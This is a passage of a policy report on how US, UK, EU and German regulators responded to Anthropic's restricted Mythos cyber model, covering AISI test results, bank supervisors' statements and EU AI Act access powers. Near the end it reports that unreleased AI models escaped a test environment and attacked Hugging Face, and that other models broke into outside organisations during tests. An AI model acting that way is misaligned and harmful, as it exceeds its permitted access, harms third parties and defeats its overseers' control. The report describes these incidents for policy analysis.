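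Regulators classify all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could endanger the wider financial system. The Fed chair usually keeps some distance from the Treasury, and some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials saw a systemic risk.

Other central banks moved quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on Friday, April 10. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* describes the British authorities' plans as following the emergency meeting in Washington, and on April 15 the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, named Mythos in a speech in New York. This sequence doesn't prove that the Washington meeting prompted the other responses, since Anthropic's announcement was public. But unlike the announcement, the meeting gave foreign supervisors a sign that senior officials outside the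 company were worried.

That sign was much weaker evidence if Bessent and Powell had only heard a briefing from Anthropic than if American officials had tested Mythos or seen the undisclosed flaws. Foreign supervisors could not tell which from public statements, because the Treasury did not respond to Bloomberg's questions and the Fed declined to comment. Each further meeting made the problem worse, since three worried central banks might all have been relying on the same briefing.

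The meeting was also a smaller step than the word "summons" suggests. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering, so calling them in took little effort, and officials can reasonably take such an easy precaution on thin evidence. On the other hand, the administration had no obvious reason to promote Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were fighting over that label in court.

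American officials and Anthropic gave somewhat different reasons for holding the model back. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to delay public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, saying that it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview and would release models of that class only once it had better safeguards. A foreign regulator estimating how long banks had to prepare would have reached different answers from the two accounts.

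### The sceptics of April

Schneier made the best-known charge of hype in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security, April 13, 2026). He called the episode "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. OpenAI soon announced that it would not release a similar model to the public either, which he attributed to envy of the coverage.

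People who quoted that line often left out the rest of the post. Schneier also wrote that the new models were better at building exploits without human help, and that everyone panicking was "correct about the problem", though nobody could be sure of the timing. Schneier and Lie took Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness. The independent developer Simon Willison had reached a similar view on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

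Schneier and Lie's argument about financial software mattered more to bank supervisors. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and Linux, so Mythos would probably be worse at attacking regional banking software and custom-built financial systems on its own. But an attacker who already knew such a system well could use the model to probe it, and Anthropic's engineers lack the specialist knowledge to look for its flaws first.

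Aisle offered the most concrete challenge. It took flaws from Anthropic's announcement and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight models spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a major success. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, but one small model worked out the essentials. Fort concluded that a good system for searching, checking and fixing code matters more than the model inside it. Aisle sells such a system, so the conclusion suits its business, but it published its transcripts for others to inspect.

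The test skipped the hardest part of the search, because Aisle had already isolated the faulty function before it asked the models about it, whereas Mythos had started with a whole project. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, adds that the cheap models received very detailed context and hints. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish, and none of them found the method that Mythos had used to complete its FreeBSD exploit. On April 9, after a reader's challenge, Aisle also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one recognised in all three attempts that the code was now safe. Three reported a flaw every time, which suggests that they had not really detected the flaw in the original code.

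Other people overstated Aisle's result when they repeated it. Schneier wrote that Aisle had been able to "replicate the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found", without mentioning that Aisle had told the models where to look. A regulator who relied on that summary might have decided that Mythos was nothing special, but would still have had reason for concern. If cheap public models could do most of what Mythos did, Anthropic's restrictions protected banks much less than they appeared to, and the banks had less time to prepare.

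David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, doubted that finding more flaws would change much. He told Fortune (2026) that companies find them every day and "have a pile of them that we just don't fix". Anthropic's own figures support him, since maintainers had fixed under 1% of what Mythos found. However, unfixed flaws become more dangerous as exploits become easier to develop. Carlini and colleagues reported that turning a publicly known flaw into a working attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and that Mythos did it much faster without help. A bank that has put off a known repair because few criminals could exploit the flaw would have to reconsider the delay.

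Some bankers saw less of a break with the past. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, said the latest models were apparently much more capable but that the threat was "on a continuum" the bank had long dealt with. Robin Vince, who runs BNY, called Mythos an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology". S&P Global took both remarks from investor calls, where executives have reason to sound calm. But JPMorgan was also one of the few banks whose staff could use the model.

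David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeatedly posted doubts about Anthropic's claims over the weekend after the Treasury meeting, according to The Next Web. His old job gave those doubts weight abroad. But Bessent and Hassett, who were still in government, were treating the matter as urgent, so a foreign regulator could find support for either view among people close to the president. AISI gave the better reply to Sacks, because it had tested Mythos itself and described the results by the middle of the month.

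Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the news agency AFP that it "is challenging" when the time needed to discover a flaw falls from months to hours or seconds. But he also saw "a real opportunity here to fix a lot of the internet's hidden bugs".

That opportunity depends on people fixing flaws about as fast as AI finds them. A spokesperson for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing fixes could become "structurally inadequate". The opportunity also depends on who can use the model. ING, the largest bank in the Netherlands, was relying on suppliers inside Project Glasswing to help strengthen its defences.

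## Britain: regulators with a government test result

British regulators had better evidence about Mythos than most of their foreign counterparts, because another part of their government, AISI, had tested it. Anthropic gave AISI early access, and AISI published its results within a week of the announcement. According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification while prominent researchers disagreed about the claims. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, had dismissed the reaction as "drama".

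No law obliged Anthropic to share the model, but the company had worked with government testers before. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. AISI had been measuring the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, so it already had tests ready. It later called its April work "pre-deployment testing", which suggests that the testing began before April 7.

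### What AISI measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) started with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden flag. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each exercise tests one skill, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can run attacks safely. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16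 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

Mythos's performance was uneven, which those averages don't show. Since three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. With three successes in only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65% by the usual statistical standard. A regulator could safely conclude that Mythos sometimes takes over such a network, but could not tell how often.

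Mythos failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against treating the failure as reassurance for utilities. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI also described the limits of its tests. The test networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the tests did not penalize Mythos for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. It concluded that Mythos, once inside, could by itself attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A large bank should be well defended, so the tests were least informative about the firms whose failure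 would do the most damage. They were more informative about the danger to small firms, including some that supply the banks.

The limit on computing, by contrast, made Mythos look weaker than it was. AISI capped each attempt on the ranges at 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap. At the prices Anthropic had set for members of Project Glasswing, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount. A well-funded attacker with access to the model could afford to let it run longer.

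AISI independently confirmed that Mythos was a real advance on Opus 4.6. It did not confirm Anthropic's headline claim about thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, because its published tests used targets that AISI had prepared itself.

### A stronger version in May

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing because no model had finished that range before.

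Anthropic supplied the newer version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early version, whose cyber abilities were very close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from a much stronger one that went to Glasswing participants. So AISI's April results, the best independent evidence at the time, probably understated the abilities of the model that JPMorgan and other members were using. Both versions had the same name, and a bank supervisor reading the April results would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

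AISI also tracks the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos then scored well above both trends. AISI could not say how far above, because Mythos solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI is now building ranges with active defences, which would help show how models perform against defended systems, the question that matters most to large banks.

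### How the result reached firms

Banks get most of their advice from bodies other than AISI. AISI works with organisations that publish guidance for businesses, such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. In its April post, AISI briefly advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to what, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It referred them to the NCSC for more detail, including to Cyber Essentials, a scheme for protection against common online threats. The NCSC later published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

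None of this advice was new, which makes sense because AISI had found that Mythos broke into networks with weak security, and ordinary precautions make such networks more secure.

In finance, the main channel was the Bank of England's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), through which the authorities work with firms to keep services running during a disruption. CMORG held a webinar on reducing the risks from frontier AI on May 14. The next day, more than five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a joint statement to the firms they regulate.

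The statement begins by saying that boards and senior managers should understand the risks from frontier AI well enough to set strategy. Their spending decisions should take account of old systems that the supplier no longer supports. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance.

The most demanding request is that firms be able to assess, rank and fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", using automation where appropriate. The authorities acknowledge that this creates operational risks, since a hurried software update can take down a payment system. Firms should be equally ready to assess, rank and fix flaws that outsiders discover, and should know which external software and services their networks depend on, including open-source code.

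In the rest of the statement, the regulators say firms should limit damage by restricting access to their systems and data, considering automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks, and being able to recover quickly. For recovery, they refer firms to effective practices that the regulators had published in October 2025, six months before Mythos.

A note at the end says the statement "is not intended to introduce new expectations" and only reinforces existing messages. The main text is firmer, telling firms that they "need to take action" in line with existing operational resilience rules. These can both be true, because a rule that requires adequate defences demands more work when attackers become more capable. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the statement this way and advises clients to expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more demanding threat.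 It also recommends that firms record their reasons for using or not using AI-enabled defences, because the statement doesn't make clear whether every firm has to consider them.

The statement sets no deadline and includes no request for firms to report back. Banks can therefore fix their most important systems first, but the statement alone gives the authorities no way to know which banks have acted.

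### Better than "a skilled practitioner"?

The statement also says that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at significantly higher speed, greater scale and lower cost.

AISI's results support part of this. AISI wrote in April that Mythos could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days. It also grades its capture-the-flag exercises by difficulty, and its "expert" level is harder than its "practitioner" level. A model that succeeds 73% of the time at expert level could reasonably be called better than a skilled practitioner at that kind of exercise.

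But AISI used human experts to establish how long tasks take, not to compete against Mythos. It timed them on only a little over a third of the tasks in the suite behind its trend estimates and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Neither of its posts reports how often the humans failed, how long Mythos took or what the runs cost, so they do not establish the claims about speed and cost. The stronger version of Mythos failed 4 times out of 10 on a network that AISI thinks a human could take over in 20 hours. Nobody was defending that network, and much of a skilled attacker's work is avoiding detection.

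Another outside test found similar limits. The security firm XBOW had ten experts examine Mythos and called it "a major advance" in finding vulnerabilities. But The Decoder reports that XBOW rated it only "fair" or "mediocre" on some tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run.

The joint statement goes further than the results AISI had published, which supported only the narrower claim that the best model can sometimes take over a weakly defended company network without human help. Its wording is closer to Anthropic's claim in April that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled humans. The authorities may have had private evidence from AISI or the NCSC, but they cited none for their broader claim, so a bank's security team had no way to check it.

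The narrower claim would have led to nearly the same advice, because installing updates and restricting access are worth doing either way. But it might have led to different budgets, since a board that believes any criminal with a frontier model can outperform its security staff will probably spend more, and sooner, than one that has read AISI's caveats.

### Andrew Bailey's two jobs

The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders. The FSB coordinates the work of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, which decide what to require of their own banks. As chair, Bailey could raise Mythos with officials around the world, and his own government was among the few that had tested it.

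He had an early chance in April, when finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They had expected to talk about the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Bailey called it "a very serious challenge for all of us" and said regulators would have to evaluate the threat quickly. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, expected the subject to be essential to the international agenda for months. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think there was a governance framework for such models.

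Much of this concern was based on Anthropic's account. Some European regulators complained that they lacked information because most of them had been unable to test the model. An executive at a large European bank said the matter was serious "if what they say is true", but that it was too early to know. Bailey himself raised the evidence dilemma, warning that rules written too early might distort the technology's development.

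Bailey then asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members on the cyber flaws found by Mythos. National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*, citing a Financial Times report of May 18, says the company agreed. For many members, the briefing was a substitute for using the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws* reports that the White House had recently asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely.

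The briefing gave officials a chance to ask questions, but it was not independent evidence. Anthropic also had reason to be careful about details, because the FSB's members include China, where it does not allow access to Mythos, and it probably would not want to describe unfixed flaws to every government present. According to press reports, the briefing would cover weaknesses in the financial system's defences, which is more specific than Anthropic's April claims about operating systems and browsers.

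The FSB's most detailed publication since then is about how financial firms adopt AI themselves. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes the consultation report, which has 12 practices for firms to consider. The FSB published the final version in October. The practices may make a bank's own use of AI safer, but the fear in April was about what attackers would do with AI.

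Bailey addressed that fear in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated August 28. According to the Financial Stability Board's summary (2026), he identified cyber risk as the most immediate concern from frontier AI. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his two previous letters had focused on other matters, including the Middle East and private credit.

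The main concern in the letter was that many financial firms rely on the same few technology suppliers, so one successful attack could disrupt them all at once. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that Bailey told firms to prepare for such an attack and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning onto machines with nothing installed. The concern about suppliers fits AISI's evidence better than the claim about skilled practitioners does, because an attacker who can't break into a well-defended bank may still get into a supplier with weaker security. The Record adds that suppliers such as Microsoft were issuing more security fixes, but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

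Bailey also wanted governments to support the safe release of advanced models, and warned that many countries lacked safeguards for it. The FSB cannot easily bring this about, because most of its members supervise banks in countries with no legal power over Anthropic or OpenAI, and its American members are also financial authorities.

AI has stayed on the FSB's agenda, although the subject has broadened. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduces an October announcement that safe adoption of AI will remain an important part of the FSB's work in 2027. At its meeting in Basel on November 16 and 17, the FSB warned about the debt that companies are taking on to invest in AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). If AI earns less than investors expect, some of those companies may be unable to repay. A central bank can study that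 risk with its usual financial data, without access to a model.

### The limits of British access

In July, AISI ran cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that comparable American organisations did get access, and that AISI had never before been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

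A fuller explanation emerged later that month. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

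That aim is understandable, but it slows Britain down. A British bank might face attackers with a comparable model before AISI could tell anyone what the model does. AISI also loses influence over the product. eWeek points out that a test after release can still find problems but comes too late to change the safeguards before launch.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already dropped the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, but neither the White House nor the companies had responded to requests for comment. Even if the report is correct, developers are only allowed to share their models, not required to.

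The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects differing reactions from British and American commentators. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the missed tests a loss for safety generally, because he thinks AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on labs volunteering for tests "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

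A British law could require testing before a developer sells a model in Britain, and developers who want British customers would have a reason to comply. Such a law probably would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had offered that model only to a group of American organisations, so there was no British release for the law to cover.

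## The European Union and Germany: five months of asking for access

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned about Mythos almost immediately, without having used it. The OECD's *German Cybersecurity Agency Warns of AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery Risks* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, is dated April 9, two days after Anthropic's announcement. BSI president Claudia Plattner expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities" and said this raised questions of national and European security and sovereignty.

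Plattner was open about her evidence. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reports that the BSI had not yet been able to test Mythos but had learned something about how it works by talking to the developers. That evidence was thin, but her forecast did not need much more, because software makers would soon have far more flaws to fix if Anthropic's claims were even roughly right. Since Plattner said that the BSI had not tested Mythos, German companies could decide how much weight to give her warning.

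Most other European agencies knew even less. Politico surveyed eight agencies and found that only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. A spokesman for the Dutch agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details", Gizmodo reports. Access to the model would have let Dutch engineers look for flaws themselves, though it would not have given them those details, most of which Anthropic was withholding.

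heise online describes Anthropic as favouring its home market, but nationality can't be the whole explanation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed on April 21 that CISA, the American agency that helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattacks, had no access to Mythos either, although some other American agencies were using it. Britain's AISI had tested it before most American banks could.

Some German researchers found a way to get answers without access. The Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a group including the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy commissioned tests from Anthropic and OpenAI. Commissioning tests is better than getting a briefing if the researchers choose the questions, but they still have to trust the companies to run the tests properly.

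### Why the AI Act did not reach Mythos in April

The EU already had a law for models of this kind. GGI, a network of law and accounting firms, notes that the AI Act mentions offensive cyber capabilities, including finding and exploiting flaws, when it describes the risks of powerful models. The Act as amended in July 2026, reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026), applies to foreign developers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market.

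Timing was one obstacle. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but Mythos was too new to qualify. So for almost four months after the announcement, the Commission could not have compelled Anthropic to do anything under these rules, even if the company had been selling Mythos across Europe.

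The second obstacle was that Anthropic was not selling the model in the EU. The Act's duties depend on a developer "placing on the market" a model, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that "making available" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. heise online concluded in April that European authorities were "formally powerless", and that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, had the same limit.

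That conclusion was probably right about Mythos in April, when the named partners were all American. But the definition of placing a model on the market does not require a public launch, so supplying the model to a single European company might be enough. The Commission's guidelines also count some models that a developer uses only internally, if that use is essential to something the developer offers its customers or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to run a service for European customers could therefore fall under the law. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they indicate how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

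The position became less clear in the summer. Anthropic released Fable 5 much more widely than Mythos 5, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes Fable 5 as the same model with more restrictions. If that is correct and Anthropic offers Fable 5 to European customers, the Commission could argue that the underlying model is already on the EU market under another name. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions make Fable 5 a different product.

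Anthropic had also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document explaining how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Lucilla Sioli directs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli told members of the European Parliament in May that she hoped Anthropic, as a signatory, would honour its commitments if it released Mythos to the public. At that stage, the signature gave the Commission detailed promises to compare with Anthropic's conduct, but no right to test a model that the company was keeping out of Europe.

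### From a declined hearing to an offer

The Commission therefore had to ask Anthropic for access. On May 6, Sioli confirmed to the Parliament's internal market committee that her office had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained access. She still said that the model had significant capabilities "in our analysis of the model", and that other models would soon have them too. The AI Office could not run Mythos, so it must have based this analysis on what others had found or said. The assessment was reasonable because AISI's results were public by then, but it was not a second independent test.

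The committee had invited Anthropic to discuss the model's cyber risks, but the company declined, reportedly because of the short notice. Its absence made it easier for OpenAI to look cooperative. Politico reported on May 11 that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model for finding and exploiting flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help Europe defend its institutions, utilities and infrastructure. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 Cyber and says the offer left European regulators just as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation.

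OpenAI had a commercial reason to be generous, but its offer was still useful. The early version of Mythos was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so a European agency that tested OpenAI's model could have learned quite a lot about the danger Anthropic had announced, though it could not have known that at the time.

The Commission's public position became firmer. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". He did not say how the Commission would get around the market requirement if Anthropic still kept the model out of Europe. Also in May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to call for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Commission officials also travelled to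 San Francisco.

Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA supports national cyber agencies and gives technical advice, but it doesn't enforce the AI Act. Anthropic was therefore adding ENISA as another defender that could use Mythos to find flaws, not accepting an inspection by the AI Office.

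The Next Web attributes the change to combined pressure from the European Central Bank (ECB), finance ministers and the Commission. That is plausible, but Anthropic was about to add around 150 organisations to the programme anyway, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

### Three months of arguing over terms

Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos but had not yet granted it. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández reports that an ENISA source said nothing had been confirmed, and another source said the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access". heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

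To find flaws in a government's software with a model that runs on the developer's servers, a cyber agency may have to send the code to the developer or let the model connect to the government's systems. The developer might then be able to see the code and any flaws in it, which the agency has good reason to hide from a foreign company. But the developer also has good reason to monitor how people use a dangerous model. This conflict may help explain why a deal that both sides welcomed in June took until September.

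The American government also interrupted the process in June, when an export order forced Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 worldwide. After officials lifted the order on June 30, the model was at first available only to approved American organisations.

On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after the first announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA received within about a week of its release on September 3. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because it had released Astra while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos 5. But it suggests that ENISA could start testing quickly when a developer was willing to give it access.

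ENISA got Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, and it may use the model only for defence. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because two versions with the same name performed very differently on AISI's cyber ranges in the spring. ENISA's results may not apply to the model that American organisations are using.

It is also unclear what ENISA would do with a worrying result. It could warn national agencies and software makers, but it can't order Anthropic to change the model. It could pass its findings to the AI Office, which might be able to order a change if Mythos 5 falls under the AI Act.

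### The plan for structured access

The Commission had already begun working on a way to avoid negotiating each case from scratch. On July 7 it published an action plan that promised a European "blueprint" for structured access to advanced models, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Structured access means a developer gives chosen users a model under agreed conditions instead of releasing it to everyone. The Commission and ENISA are writing the blueprint together. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said it would help developers and European organisations work out who should get access and on what terms.

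The plan's second part is a secure platform where ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, can test AI for cybersecurity, including in simulated environments. The Commission wants it ready by the end of 2026. It is supposed to help operators in finance, energy, health, transport and public administration learn to use such models safely. Depending on how the Commission builds it, the platform might also help with the dispute over who can see European code, because an agency could test a model on simulated systems before connecting it to real ones.

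Separately, the Commission will fund a European capacity to evaluate models, which should be operational in 2027 and will support the AI Office. Until then, the EU will have fewer testers than Britain. Agence Europe reports that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. In April, Politico reported that some AI Office officials thought the office was understaffed and lacked the authority to handle a major crisis. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

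The blueprint could save time if developers accept it, because the two sides would no longer have to work out security conditions while a new model was already in use elsewhere. But it is only guidance, so it cannot compel a developer to offer access or the American government to allow it. Virkkunen acknowledged a version of this problem when she said Europe could not rely only on foreign products for capabilities critical to its security. Her longer-term answer is to build European frontier models, which would require private investment far beyond what public funds can provide.

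### What the AI Office can now demand

Since August 2, the AI Office has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

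The right of access is much broader than anything Anthropic offered ENISA. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since August 10, appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A Commission decision can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and every level of access the company's own employees have. The developer must meet a deadline and may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Access this broad could be scored at the full 1.0 on Mehta's scale for adjusting testing hours.

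The detailed rules allow the Commission to stop a developer from offering a model on the market in urgent cases with a risk of serious harm, based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. This seems to contradict Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, who told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the market and can only impose fines. Scannell also said that such a restriction might not matter if the model remained available on the internet, as happened with DeepSeek's weights after Italy banned the app.

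The AI Office has begun with its mildest power, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some news coverage mixed up two sets of requests, including The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which reports that more than 30 companies received requests after the summer's security incidents. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright, while certain developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

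Companies must answer requests for information. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. By early December, these requests were the only new power the AI Office was publicly known to have used. It had not announced any order for access to Mythos or another model.

The incidents behind some of the questions also test how far the AI Act reaches. In July, unreleased OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before going public. Even if the officials are right, the Commission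 heard about the attacks only because the developers chose to report them or accepted that they had to.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asks developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

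Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters probably were not thinking of a model that leaves its test environment by itself. The Commission told MLex that internal use "might constitute market placement" and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the law, answered that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent operates in the real world.

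The Commission's answer to this question will also affect future models like Mythos. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, at least when it has effects in Europe, the AI Office could demand access to a model that its developer has never offered to European customers. If it does not count, a developer can avoid the office's oversight by using its most capable model only internally.

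### Bank supervisors and the Bundesbank

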